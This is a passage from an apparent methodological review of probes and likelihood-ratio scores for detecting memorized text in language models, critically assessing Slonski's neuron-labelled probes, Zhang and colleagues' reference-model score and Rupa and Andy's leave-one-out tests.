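Slonski trained linear and two-layer probes on each type of activation. The probes classified held-out tokens with 99.9% accuracy, but this figure measures their agreement with neuron 1857, which had labelled the held-out tokens as well as the training tokens. For example, the neuron might label 1,000 tokens as memorized when 50 of them belong to disclaimers that the model can predict without having memorized them. A probe that copied the neuron would then score higher on these tokens (100%) than one that labelled them all correctly (95%).

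Agreement should be easy to reach near layer 10, because the neuron is itself much like a linear probe. It starts from a weighted sum of the residual stream. The colour scale for neuron 6181 goes down to −6, far below anything that Pythia's non-linear function can output, so Slonski probably recorded the weighted sums directly. In Pythia, the attention block and the MLP of a layer also work in parallel, a design choice that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pythia*. The neurons of layer 10 therefore read the stream as it leaves layer 9. A linear probe at that point could match the labels almost perfectly by learning the weights of neuron 1857. (The match would not be exact, because the model rescales the stream before the MLP reads it.)

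Accuracy was already very high at layer 3, long before the model computes neuron 1857. A probe there must use other information that predicts the neuron's later value. That information might be an early sign of recitation, or it might be genre. Slonski acknowledges that the memorized tokens come from particular kinds of text, such as speeches, books, licences and disclaimers, while the novel tokens can come from any kind, so a probe could do well on this test by recognising legal language.

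### A test within genres

In response, Slonski ran the two-layer probe on a curated set in which the memorized and novel samples came from the same genres. Accuracy stayed near 100%. A probe that recognised only genre would have given a memorized poem and a novel poem the same label, so its accuracy would have been about 50%. Genre therefore cannot fully explain the probe's accuracy, at least for the genres in the set.

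The test may be less independent than it looks, because the paper does not say whether the curated texts are new or are the pairs that Slonski used to find the neuron. If they are the same pairs, a high score is almost guaranteed, because Slonski chose the neuron for separating those texts and the probe was trained to agree with the neuron. Even new texts could overlap with the probe's training data, since a speech as famous as the Gettysburg Address is probably in SlimPajama. Rupa and Andy later addressed this problem by testing each probe on a memorized passage left out of its training.

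Another possible explanation is that the activations track the model's confidence. The memorized texts were chosen for the corpus because the model predicted them with high confidence, so a loss threshold might also separate them well from their controls. The neuron was chosen partly using repeated text and recalled facts, which the model also often predicts confidently, and this makes the explanation somewhat less likely. But the paper reports no loss-only baseline on the curated set, so we can't tell how much the activations add to the loss there.

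Finally, the test includes only memorized texts that a person thought to try. It provides little evidence of how well the probe would work on text that the model has memorized but hardly anyone knows, such as one employee's e-mail signature.

### Flagged text with high loss

Some sequences had high probe scores even though their average loss was above 2. Slonski read 1,000 of them and sorted them by hand.

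| Type of sequence | Share of the 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Mostly well predicted, with a few large losses | 79.2% |
| Short calls to action | 10.6% |
| Short disclaimers | 7.4% |
| Unexplained | 2.8% |

Sequences with a few large losses often follow a template. A website may use the same description for thousands of products and change only the name and specifications. Suppose 15 tokens of a 20-token passage belong to the template and have a loss of 0.1 each, while the other five belong to a product's name and have a loss of 9 each. The average loss is 2.3, although the model can reproduce three quarters of the passage. Slonski counts such sequences as memorized, which is reasonable for the sequence as a whole. But the labelling rule applies to every token in a run, so the product's name counts as memorized too.

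Slonski acknowledges that the probes mislabel calls to action, such as "Click here to...", and disclaimers as memorized. These phrases are short, and their wording is so similar from one site to the next that they resemble memorized text. The neurons that distinguish memorized text had also flagged them, and the paper concludes that the probes are not at fault. That is true in that the probes learned what they were supposed to learn, but it also confirms that they reproduce the neurons' mistakes.

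The shares in the table are not general error rates, because the 1,000 sequences exclude text with a low loss, such as a disclaimer that the model predicts easily without having memorized it. To find memorized text that the probes had missed, Slonski also examined sequences with an average loss below 1 that the probes had labelled as neither memorized nor repeated. Slonski attributed all of these to other known mechanisms, but the paper gives no counts or criteria for that judgement.

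### Labels weighted by loss

To reduce the errors, Slonski trained further probes on labels that can take any value from 0 to 1. Novel tokens keep the label 0. A token that the neuron marks as memorized gets

label = (1 − min(loss, 2)/2)².

| Loss | Probability of the true token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | (1 − 0.05)² = 0.90 |
| 1 | 37% | (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |
| 2 | 14% | (1 − 1)² = 0 |

Any loss above 2 also gives 0. Squaring lowers the labels in the middle of the range. Without it, a loss of 1 would give 0.5.

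These labels can express degrees of memorization. In Slonski's example, a model that has fully memorized a passage predicts the word "provide" with nearly 100% probability, so the label is close to 1. A model that has memorized it only slightly might give "provide" 80% and "supply" 10%, for a loss of 0.22 and a label of 0.79. One such token is weak evidence of slight memorization, because a model is also less certain about a few words in text it has fully memorized, whereas in slightly memorized text it is less certain about most tokens.

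The average score fell from 0.91 to 0.27 on misclassified tokens, but only from 0.94 to 0.82 on correctly labelled memorized tokens. With a cut-off at 0.5, a token with the first group's new average score would be labelled novel, and one with the second group's would still be labelled memorized. Slonski reports only averages, so the share of tokens whose label changed is unknown.

The new labels correct mistakes only on tokens with a high loss. If the neuron flags a standard disclaimer and the model gives each token in it a probability of 95%, the labels are about 0.95, whether the model memorized the disclaimer or can simply predict its wording. The new labels also depend on both the neuron and the loss, although Slonski had turned to activations to avoid using the loss.

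### How the preceding text changes the score

A useful label should depend on whether the model is reciting, not on the surrounding text. Slonski tested this by placing various texts before a speech and averaging the probe's output over the speech's first 20 usable tokens. A score of 100 means memorized and 0 means novel. Some results for novel speeches follow.

| Text before the novel speech | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 |
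|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 14.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| "Here is a random text" | 56.2 | 15.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "Here is a passage from the Bible" | 85.9 | 58.4 | 8.7 | 2.2 |
| Five novel speeches | 44.8 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Five memorized speeches | 87.5 | 76.4 | 52.0 | 25.1 |

The model's predictions hardly changed in any of these conditions, so the higher scores are false alarms. Mentioning the Bible raises the score at layer 5 from 14 to 58, although the speech is the same, but the effect has almost disappeared by layer 15. Probes on early layers evidently respond partly to the kind of text that seems likely to follow, which makes it more plausible that genre contributed to their high accuracy on SlimPajama.

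Five memorized speeches have a longer-lasting effect. The score is still 52 at layer 9 and 25 at layer 15, and it usually drops to 0 only after the first 20 tokens. In a collection of famous quotations with a new commentary after each one, the probe would be most likely to mislabel the opening words of the commentary.

Memorized speeches were harder to disturb. Attributing them to the wrong source barely changed the layer 15 score, which was 98.9, compared with 98.6 for the speech alone. Placing them in the middle of an unrelated book lowered the score to 89.9 and raised the loss from 0.15 to 0.66.

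This stability may be limited to very famous text. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) gave three larger models the openings of 50,000 web passages from the Pile, with and without another document in front. They counted a passage as extractable if the log probability of its continuation was above −16, which for 32 tokens means a loss below 0.5 per token. Adding a document often moved passages near this threshold across it, making more of them unextractable than extractable, but almost never moved passages far from it. The speeches in Slonski's tests have a loss of only 0.15 per token, so they are probably far enough from the threshold to be stable.

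The score can also be high at a token when the model fails to predict the next one. Slonski put a full stop after every word of a text, as in "I . have . the . best . mom". The memorization score fell but the probe still detected memorized text, while the model became much worse at predicting the next word. In the memorized phrase "tears and blood", the model normally predicts "blood" with 100% probability, but with a full stop before the last word, it split its probability evenly between "blood" and "sweat".

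### Recitation and repetition

A model can also produce a text word for word because the text has already occurred in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes one mechanism, the induction head. This attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises the probability of that token coming next. If "The cat sat on the mat" appears earlier in a document, the model is more likely to continue a later "The cat" with "sat on the mat". This works even for text that was absent from the training data.

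Slonski used the same method to train a separate probe for repetition, which also reached nearly 100% accuracy, and then ran both probes on memorized speeches, each preceded by five copies of itself. The copies were exact in one version and reworded with synonyms in the other.

| Text before the memorized speech | Memorization, layer 5 | Memorization, layer 15 | Repetition, layer 5 | Repetition, layer 15 |
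|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 98.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Five copies with synonyms | 12.4 | 47.2 | 86.8 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | 15.2 | 40.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Synonymous copies also make the model worse at recitation. The loss rises from 0.15 to 0.92, which means the typical probability of the correct token falls from 86% to 40%. The lower memorization score is therefore at least partly correct. Slonski describes the result as a tug-of-war in which the model prefers repetition to memorization, and suggests that the altered copies make it less confident in text it could otherwise recite.

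Work on a different task gives some support for this. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, edited the activations of models that were answering factual questions and found it easier to make them copy from the prompt than to restore recall from their weights. But Slonski's two scores do not always move in opposite directions. With exact copies, the memorization score rises from 15 to 41 between layers 5 and 15 while the repetition score stays at 100.

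Some of the opposition may also come from the labels. When choosing the labelling neuron, Slonski treated repeated text as not memorized, so a probe trained on that neuron's labels should score lower on repeated text even if the two mechanisms never compete. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) cautions that a representation may predict whether a model follows the prompt or its memory without contributing to that choice. Slonski did suppress recitation with the memorization probe's direction, after which the model's top prediction in place of "nation" in a line of "I Have a Dream" was "house", at 22%.

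Exact copies are the more awkward case for labelling. The model has still memorized the speech and could probably recite it without the copies, but the average score of 41 would put it on the novel side of a 0.5 cut-off. That label might be acceptable to someone who wants to know whether the model is using its memory at that moment. But a person searching a collection for text that the model can recite would miss the speech in any document that repeats it, unless they also ran the probe on each passage by itself.

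## Labels from comparison with a less exposed model

The neurons that Slonski relied on in Pythia 1B flagged some predictable disclaimers as memorized. A second model can help to catch such errors by providing an estimate of how predictable each token is anyway. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, run the same text through two models. The target is the model under study, and the reference is a model with less exposure to the texts in question. The score of the token x at position t is

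ω_t = log p_target(x_t) − log p_reference(x_t),

where both models see the true tokens before x_t and the logarithm is natural.

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a target model that reproduces the training sentence "Alice's phone number is 555-0142". If the target gives "is" a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.88, the score is log(0.90/0.88) = 0.02. If the target also gives one of the digits 0.90, but the reference gives it only 0.10, the probability of a uniform guess among ten digits, the score is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. The target's loss is the same for both tokens, so it could not be used alone to distinguish them.

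The scores of a passage's tokens add up to the log of the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the reference. If each of the seven digits scores 2.2, the total is 15.4, which makes the number about 4.9 million times as probable under the target as under the reference. The "much" in "thank you very much" scores close to 0 even in the middle of a recited passage, because any competent reference also predicts it.

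The reference model should handle the language and subject of the text but have had less exposure to the text itself. It does not need to be more accurate than the target. *TRAP* (2026), which uses the same ratio, lists the usual choices. If the target has been fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower collection of text), the reference can be the model before fine-tuning. It can also be a smaller model from the target's family or a separate model trained on comparable public text.

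### Checking the score on planted text

Zhang and colleagues checked the score on tokens for which they knew how much training on the text had helped. These tokens came from canaries, sequences that an experimenter plants in one model's training data and leaves out of another's. A token's inclusion gain is the difference in its log-probability between the two models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorization of a whole document in this way, as the difference in a model's expected performance on the document with and without the document in the training data.

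On pairs of models with controlled random seeds, ω had an AUC of 0.99 for identifying the tenth of tokens with the largest inclusion gains. If the target trained on the canary and the reference did not, ω is itself a measurement of inclusion gain, so the test mostly shows that the measurement is repeatable.

In a second, more informative test, scores from a pair of Pythia 2.8B models predicted which tokens had the largest inclusion gains in Pythia 6.9B, with an AUC of 0.95. The tokens that a model can't guess without having seen the text therefore seem to be largely the same at both model sizes. The probability that Pythia 6.9B gave the true token had an AUC of only 0.48, about the same as guessing. A model that has learned a canary is probably confident about nearly all of the canary's tokens, including those it could have predicted anyway.

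The AUC fell to 0.83 in the first test and 0.81 in the second when the label was whether training on the canary had changed the model's top-ranked token. This label is closer to measuring recitation, since greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first. A digit whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.30 has a large inclusion gain, but another digit may still rank first.

Zhang and colleagues also ran an exploratory test with predictable text that the target had not trained on. With cut-offs that caught 90% of the exposed text, confidence wrongly flagged 16.5% of the unexposed text and ω flagged none. All these results concern the likelihood score, which needs two models and no activations. They do not measure the accuracy of the probe that Zhang and colleagues later built from that score.

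### Checking the score on natural text

On ordinary text from the Pile, positions with a positive score were 7.7 times as likely as the others to fall in a stretch of 20 tokens that Pythia 2.8B reproduces exactly. This ratio comes from a pool of 505 sequences that the model can recite and 1,024 control sequences. The paper's main text describes the positions as lying within a reproduced stretch, but its appendix describes them as starting one.

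A score could produce this ratio by distinguishing recited sequences from random ones, without distinguishing between tokens in the same sequence. Zhang and colleagues also checked the ranking within 399 memorized sequences. The average correlation between ω and exact reproduction was −0.02, and it was positive in only 45.6% of them. They conclude that ω does not identify which positions within a memorized sequence matter most for recitation.

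Another test used 120,780 positions from 2,745 sequences to compare how well each measure predicts where a 20-token exact continuation begins. The target's confidence did far better than ω, with an AUC of 0.91 against 0.58. This reverses the result on canaries because a model recites a passage exactly only if it ranks every true token first, including words like "is" that it could have guessed without seeing the passage, as well as the digits.

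The correlation within sequences is also weak partly because of the label ω is compared with. That label records whether an exact continuation starts at a position, which depends on the next 20 tokens, and neighbouring positions share 19 of those. The label therefore changes slowly along a passage, while ω can jump from 0.02 to 2.2 between one token and the next. Even a perfect measure of how much each token depended on exposure might correlate poorly with the label. But without a better test on natural text, the evidence that ω works for single tokens comes almost entirely from canaries.

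### The choice of reference

The score depends as much on the reference model as on the target. Zhang and colleagues tested this on canaries by keeping the target fixed and trying to separate 50 sequences it had trained on from 500 it had not. The AUC was 1.000 with a matched reference that had not trained on the canaries and 0.556 with one that had. An unrelated model also separated them perfectly, which suggests that low exposure matters more than a close match, at least for planted text.

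One reference model, a late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training), gave an AUC of 0.000, so every exposed sequence scored below every unexposed one. This is probably because the checkpoint had learned the canaries better than the target model had, which would make the canaries' scores negative.

Natural text is harder to label this way. The next table shows results for the fully trained Pythia 2.8B (143,000 steps), with its earlier checkpoints as references. The middle column gives the same kind of ratio as the 7.7 above, and the last column shows how well the average score separates the 505 recited sequences from the 1,024 controls.

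| Reference checkpoint (step) | Ratio for 20-token exact stretches | AUC for whole sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 36.9 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 9.4 | 0.71 |
| 2,000 | 7.6 | 0.66 |
| 16,000 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 72,000 | 1.4 | 0.49 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the reference's growing exposure to the same sequences. That is probably part of the cause, but the early checkpoints are also less competent. At step 512, the model has completed less than 0.4% of its training and predicts most text poorly. The target outperforms it almost wherever the target predicts well, so ω must be close to a measure of the target's confidence, which predicts exact continuation well. Some of the 36.9 may therefore come from comparing the target with a poor model of English.

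An experimenter who uses checkpoints has to accept a reference that is either less competent or more exposed to the data, because a model becomes competent by training on that data. The problem is worst for famous text. A reference good enough to predict the English of a speech has probably memorized the Gettysburg Address too, so ω would be near 0 throughout a text that the target reproduces perfectly. Most of the anthems, licences and Bible passages in Slonski's corpus would have the same problem. The score is better suited to text that one model has seen often and the other has not, such as the records a company uses to fine-tune a public model.

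Fine-tuning introduces a different error, which *TRAP* describes. A generic reference model accounts for grammar, common phrases and general knowledge, but not for what a model can legitimately learn from the new task. A target that has learned the task well therefore appears to be memorizing, even on text it has never seen. Several of Zhang and colleagues' experiments use Qwen3-0.6B fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If fine-tuning improves the model's multiplication, the correct product will score high, and so will the standard phrases of a worked solution. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a high score at a single position can reflect legitimate learning.

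### From scores to a probe

Computing ω requires running two models on text that already exists. Zhang and colleagues wanted to detect recitation from a model's activations alone, as it generated text, so that a gate could correct activations at positions where the probe fired. They used ω only to prepare the probe, by dividing positions into high-scoring (ω above 0) and low-scoring (ω of 0 or below).

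At each position they take the list of activations h from a chosen layer and the gradient g, a list of the same length. Each entry of g measures how much the model's loss would change if the corresponding activation increased slightly. They multiply every activation by every entry of the gradient and add up the results over the high-scoring positions:

M = Σ h gᵀ.

The aim is to find two directions, a probe u and a steering direction v. For any such pair,

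uᵀMv = Σ (u·h)(v·g).

The first factor is the probe's reading at a position. The second is how much a small step along v changes the loss. The sum is large if the probe's reading is large at the positions where moving along v would change the loss most.

An activation that is large on all text could dominate this sum, so Zhang and colleagues measure the background first. They average h hᵀ over the low-scoring positions and add a small constant to the diagonal, which gives a matrix C. They then require uᵀCu = 1, which fixes the average squared reading on background text at about 1. This step is called whitening. To find the best pair, they

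1. factor C into L Lᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix;
2. compute L⁻¹M;
3. take the leading pair of singular vectors of the result, the two directions of length one that the matrix links most strongly; and
4. use the right-hand vector as v, and convert the left-hand one back to the original coordinates by multiplying it by the inverse of Lᵀ, which gives u.

Suppose a model has only two activations and all the gradients point the same way. Over the high-scoring positions, the first activation's products with the gradient add up to 20, and the second's add up to 4. Without whitening, the probe would weight the activations 5 to 1. On background text, however, the first activation's square averages 100 and the second's averages 1. In this simple case, whitening divides each total by the background value, which leaves 0.2 and 4, so the probe weights the second activation 20 times as heavily as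 the first.

The paper also has a version without whitening, which subtracts the matrix for low-scoring positions from the one for high-scoring positions. This version takes the probe from the gradient side of the decomposition and the steering direction from the activation side. Zhang and colleagues used it for several of their tests on Pythia 2.8B.

Both probes compute a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe trained by logistic regression does, but their weights serve a different purpose. Logistic regression gives weight to any feature that helps separate the two sets of labels, even if it has no influence on the model's output. A feature enters Zhang and colleagues' matrix only if it occurs together with a gradient, so their method favours features present where a change to the activations would affect the prediction. This gives some evidence about what the model uses, though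 only for small changes. But the calculation does not optimize for correct classification, and it yields no offset or probability, so the experimenter has to choose a threshold separately. One threshold Zhang and colleagues use is the 90th percentile of the readings on ordinary text, at which the probe flags a tenth of that text by design.

Dividing the scores at zero is also crude because it groups slightly positive scores with large ones. In the phone-number example, "is" scores 0.02 and so falls in the high-scoring group with the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, totaling 1.72 million positions, between 47% and 94% of positions had a positive score. Large scores were much rarer, and the top tenth of positions held between 30% and 89% of the sum of all positive scores.

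For a token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to the token's raw output value has size 1 − p. Both "is" and the digit have a probability of 0.9, so the size is 0.1 for each and does not distinguish them. It is 0.01 for a token that the model recites with a probability of 0.99, and 0.50 for a half-learned token with a probability of 0.50. The matrix therefore probably depends more on tokens that the model has partly learned than on those that it recites with near certainty.

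The division still carries useful information. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the positions on TinyMem, a set of small models built for testing methods that reduce memorization. One of its mathematics models could reproduce 34.6% of the sequences in the test. Corrections based on the high-scoring positions reduced this to 0%, and corrections based on randomly chosen positions reduced it to 18.4%. Corrections based on the low-scoring positions left it almost unchanged, at 34.8%. They point out that this tests how well the directions stop recitation and does not show that the chosen tokens are memorized.

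The probe's results are weaker than the score's results on canaries. Its AUC for whole sequences was 0.78–0.81 on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.90–0.93 on Llama-3.2-1B. These figures were stable when Zhang and colleagues resampled the data, so they don't depend on a few unusual sequences, but a probe that had learned to recognise the fine-tuning task would be stable too. Zhang and colleagues don't state the number of sequences, the layer or how they divided the data, which makes the figures hard to compare with other probes' results. They also give no AUC for single tokens, and it is unclear what one would measure without true token labels.

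### What a token label can mean

On Qwen3 with GSM8K, runs of positive scores averaged 1.64 tokens, and 60.8% of them were a single token long. An extraction test, by contrast, requires 32 or 50 correct tokens in a row. Runs of heads from a fair coin average two tosses, so the positive scores cluster no more than chance would produce. One might expect longer runs if recitation were a state that the model entered at the start of a passage and left at the end.

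The first version of *GSS* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) described memorization itself as "sparse, intermittent, and token-conditioned". The current version says, more carefully, that the runs describe the likelihood signal, not the length of memorized passages. The change is justified because tokens that both models can predict will interrupt the high scores in a recited sentence, even if the target is drawing on its memory throughout. When both models are almost certain of a token, tiny differences between them can also flip the sign of ω.

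Slonski accepted only runs of at least ten tokens, which might make the labels more reliable. Zhang and colleagues tested a mild version of this rule on their probe by correcting the activations only after it had fired at two positions in a row. On Pythia 2.8B, this reduced recitation by 49.0 percentage points, compared with 52.3 when one position was enough. On a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the reduction was only 14.8 points, compared with 45.8. Evidently, discarding isolated readings as noise would lose much of the useful signal in the Qwen model.

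Single tokens may not be the right unit for explaining recitation either. Zhang and colleagues ran a counterfactual test of single tokens in 111 sequences that the model could recite. They classed the outcome as redundant in 76% of cases and as critical to exact reproduction in only 4%. The classes rest on rules of thumb, and the 4% is about four sequences, but the result is what one would expect if the earlier context usually gives the model several ways to recover the passage.

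A token can therefore be memorized in two senses. It may belong to a passage that the model recites, or its probability may have risen because the model trained on that passage. In Alice's sentence, "is" is memorized only in the first sense, while the digits are memorized in both. Whether a token counts as memorized depends on the extraction test in the first sense and on the reference model in the second. A probe trained on the first kind of label can succeed by detecting something that stays constant throughout the passage, but the output of a probe trained on the second kind has to change from word to word. The two probes could label "is" differently and both be correct, so comparing their accuracies would mean little unless both were tested on the same labels.

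## Testing a probe on passages left out of its training

Whatever labelling method an experimenter uses, a probe may learn only to recognise the words in its training examples. Rupa and Andy found this with probes trained on one memorized text and one control, so they train each probe on several memorized passages and test it on one left out of training. To label that passage correctly, the probe has to use something that memorized passages have in common.

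### The leave-one-out design

For Pythia-70M, Rupa and Andy used eight short texts: the openings of four software licences, two standard lines of Python code, a Creative Commons notice and the "lorem ipsum" filler text. They kept a text if its tokens had an average log-probability above −2.0. A Wikipedia passage about the Python language scored −3.75, so they dropped it.

They then wrote two paraphrases of each text, replacing the distinctive words but keeping the style. The MIT licence, for example, begins "Permission is hereby granted". Its first paraphrase begins "Permission is explicitly denied, under all conditions", and its second, which strays further from the original, begins "Authorization is hereby withheld, universally and permanently". Each paraphrase was meant to be text the model had not memorized, with an average log-probability below −3.0.

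Every text appears after each of 24 neutral prefixes, and Rupa and Andy record the residual stream at the text's last token. This gives 24 slightly different sets of activations per text at every depth. Depth 0 is the stream before the first layer, and depth 6 is the stream after the last layer of Pythia-70M. At each depth, they

1. set aside one memorized passage and its paraphrase;
2. fit a linear probe by logistic regression to the other seven pairs, which supply 168 memorized examples and 168 controls;
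3. test the probe on the 24 memorized and 24 control versions of the passage they set aside; and
4. repeat this with each of the other passages set aside in turn, and average the accuracies.

At depth 6, the average accuracy was 0.992. The probes made one mistake in 48 on the GPL licence, two on the Creative Commons notice and none on the other six passages. The "lorem ipsum" result is the most impressive because nothing else in the pool resembles that passage, whereas a probe tested on one licence has trained on three others that share much of its wording and style.

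The prefixes make the test look larger than it is. A probe that labels a passage correctly after one neutral sentence will usually do so after the other 23, so the 384 test examples provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

### Shuffled labels and second paraphrases

Rupa and Andy compare this accuracy with two controls. In one, they shuffle the labels of the training examples and run the same test. The idea comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019), which gave each word a random label, so that a probe could do well only by memorizing the assignments. In a leave-one-out test, memorized assignments don't help with a new passage, so accuracy should be about 0.5. On Pythia-70M it ranged from 0.375 to 0.549 depending on the depth. The average is close to 0.5, but the spread shows how far chance can move accuracy with eight passages.

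The other control deals with the wording of the paraphrases. They may all share some habit of their writer, such as a preference for formal synonyms. A probe that detected this habit would also succeed on a new passage, without measuring memorization. Rupa and Andy therefore repeat the procedure with the first paraphrases in place of the memorized passages and the second paraphrases in place of the first. The model has memorized neither set, so a probe that can tell them apart must be using something other than memorization.

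On Pythia-70M, accuracy on this control stayed between 0.455 and 0.568. It rose to roughly 0.7 in the middle layers of GPT-2 Medium and 0.8 in those of Mistral-7B. This is probably because the second paraphrases are all further from the originals and share the oddness of heavily reworded text, which larger models may represent more clearly. Without this control, someone testing Mistral-7B could have mistaken up to 0.3 of accuracy above chance for memorization.

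The measure that Rupa and Andy report is the gap between the two accuracies at depth d:

gap(d) = accuracy(memorized against first paraphrase) − accuracy(first against second paraphrase).

At depth 4 of Pythia-70M, accuracy is 0.924, compared with 0.494 for the control, a gap of 0.430. At depth 6, accuracy is 0.992, compared with 0.455 for the control, a gap of 0.537, but 0.045 of that gap exists only because the control fell below 0.5.

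The subtraction removes only differences that also separate the two paraphrases from each other. The MIT licence grants permission, and both of its paraphrases refuse it. A probe that distinguished granting from refusing would separate the licence from its first paraphrase but not the first paraphrase from the second, so its whole advantage would be counted as memorization. This could affect the results for the licences, which are half the pool, but it can't explain success on mock Latin.

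### The gap across models

| Model | Memorized passages | Mean gap over all layers | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 8 | 0.347 | 0.537 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 7 | 0.191 | 0.449 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.297 | 0.471 |

The means exclude depth 0, where a probe can read the identity of the last token directly. Rupa and Andy fit new probes for every model, so the table shows that their procedure finds a gap in three architectures, but not whether a probe from one would work on another.

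Model size made little difference within the Pythia family. With the same seven passages, the mean gap was 0.323 for the 70M model, 0.278 for 160M, 0.334 for 410M and 0.274 for 1B. Rupa and Andy report that these gaps were between 5.1 and 8.2 standard deviations above the shuffled-label control. However, they calculated the standard deviations from how the control varied between layers of the same model. All the layers process the same seven passages, so these standard deviations don't measure how much the gap would change with different passages.

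When Rupa and Andy resampled the neutral prefixes for GPT-2 Medium, the 95% interval for the mean gap was only 0.184 to 0.203. When they left out one passage at a time, the gap ranged from 0.095 to 0.250. It was always positive, but a single passage could halve it.

The paraphrase control is also an estimate, and a different set of second paraphrases would give a different value. *Excess Separability* examines the same problem in a test for benchmark contamination that also subtracts a baseline from a probe's accuracy. The baseline changed with each new split of the control texts, and its standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the chance distribution used in the significance test. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value of the paper's only significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745, so it was no longer significant. Rupa and Andy's gaps are far larger than the effects in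 that study, but they come from one set of second paraphrases and don't account for how much another set would change them.

### An untrained network also has a gap

A network with random weights has memorized nothing, so its gap should be zero if the gap measured only memorization. Rupa and Andy ran the seven-passage test on a randomly initialized Pythia-70M and found a mean gap of 0.188, nearly three fifths of the trained model's 0.323.

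An untrained transformer still combines each token with earlier ones through random weights, so the activations at the last token depend on the wording of the whole passage. Belinkov reviews earlier studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from random features, and recommends comparing a probe on a trained model with that baseline. Here the baseline shows that the second paraphrases don't remove all the effects of wording.

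The gap appears at different depths in the trained and untrained models. In the untrained network, it was largest after the first layer, at 0.327, and fell to −0.042 by the last layer. In the trained model, it reached 0.643 at depth 4 and was still 0.241 at depth 6. Rupa and Andy therefore base their claims on the deeper layers, and the comparison at depth 6 supports them. The averages give weaker support, because the mean gap for the trained GPT-2 Medium, 0.191, is almost the same as the untrained Pythia's, and Rupa and Andy did not run an untrained GPT-2 Medium for comparison.

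In one of two further tests that deal with wording more directly, Rupa and Andy built 12 memorized and control continuations for Pythia-70M that share an opening and have matching token distributions. From depth 2 onward, accuracy on held-out passages was between 0.640 and 0.727, compared with 0.794 to 0.992 in the main test. Some of the signal therefore remains when the vocabulary is the same, but it is much weaker.

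The other test is closer to Slonski's same-genre test. Rupa and Andy applied a probe trained at depth 21 of GPT-2 Medium, without refitting, to 19 legal passages that the model had not memorized. It labelled 14.9% of them as memorized, while a probe on the embeddings labelled 93.9%. The embedding probe had evidently learned to recognise legal English, and by depth 21 the probes were using something more specific.

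A random network is also a rather weak baseline, because it lacks everything a model learns from text, including grammar. A better comparison is a trained network that never memorized the passages. For a toy problem, Rupa and Andy trained a four-layer network with about 810,000 weights to recite fixed continuations of nine openings, and tested whether a probe could distinguish these openings from nine control openings. They then trained a second network on the same eighteen openings, but with a freshly sampled continuation each time, so there was nothing fixed to memorize. The probe's best accuracy was 1.000 on the first network and 0.661 on the second. This is good evidence that the probe detects an effect of memorization in the toy network. Doing the same for Pythia would require retraining it without the passages.

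### Memorization or ease of prediction

A signal that comes from training may still not be specific to memorized text. Rupa and Andy chose memorized passages that the model gave a high probability and paraphrases that it gave a low one. The log-probability thresholds were −2.0 and −3.0 for Pythia-70M, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 14% and 5%, and −1.5 and −2.5 for GPT-2 Medium. The two classes therefore differ by design in how easy they are to predict. The paraphrase control can't remove that difference, because both sets of paraphrases are hard to predict.

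The upper threshold is also a loose definition of memorized, because the screen does not require the model to recite anything. The BSD licence passed with an average of −1.987, though a few unpredictable words at the start can lower the average of a short text that the model otherwise knows well.

Probing at the last token makes this worry more serious, because the model has by then processed the entire passage and its activations may reflect how well it predicted the earlier tokens. *Excess Separability* avoids a similar problem with benchmark questions by reading the activations before the answer appears, since activations taken afterward could simply reflect whether the answer was easy for the model.

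One of Rupa and Andy's controls also suggests that the probes may respond to ease of prediction. On GPT-2 Medium, the probes labelled code from a control pool as memorized at several depths. Several of the snippets had average log-probabilities between −1.12 and −1.41, above the screening threshold, so Rupa and Andy count the labels as correct detections. This assumes that easily predicted text is memorized, but a probe that responds to ease of prediction should flag these snippets too.

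Rupa and Andy built a second, larger pool without selecting documents by likelihood. They sampled 4,000 documents from the Pile, Pythia's training set, and ran each one through Pythia-70M with teacher forcing. They scored each document by the share of its tokens that the model ranked first and took the top 30 as the memorized pool. They used two separate groups from the bottom of the ranking, with the same mix of sources, as controls. The model ranked the true token first 98.0% of the time in the memorized pool and 35.3% in the matched controls.

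The gap on this pool was largest at depth 3, at 0.413. The probe's accuracy there was 0.965, which is 10.5 standard deviations above the average from 200 shufflings of the labels. The gap also depended much less on individual texts, staying between 0.362 and 0.459 whichever document Rupa and Andy left out.

This pool addresses the objection that seven or eight passages are too few, and it shows that the result doesn't depend on how someone wrote the paraphrases. It is less useful for separating memorization from ease of prediction. Looking the documents up in the Pile verifies membership, but the controls also come from the Pile, so membership doesn't distinguish the three groups. The memorized group differs in that the model predicts its next tokens correctly, which it would also do on a counting sequence it had never seen. Rupa and Andy chose this score because repetitive boilerplate can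 have a high likelihood whether or not the model has stored it, but boilerplate will usually score well here too. Twenty-eight of the 30 documents are from GitHub, where templates and repetition are common.

The probe tests lack a comparison like the one Cooper and colleagues made with a chatbot, which could repeat seen and unseen passages equally well. An equivalent test for a probe would use unseen text that the probed model predicts as well as it predicts the memorized pool. If the probe labelled that text as novel, ease of prediction could not explain the label. Scores from a reference model with less exposure to the passages could help to choose the memorized ones, by showing which passages the probed model predicts well only because it trained on them.

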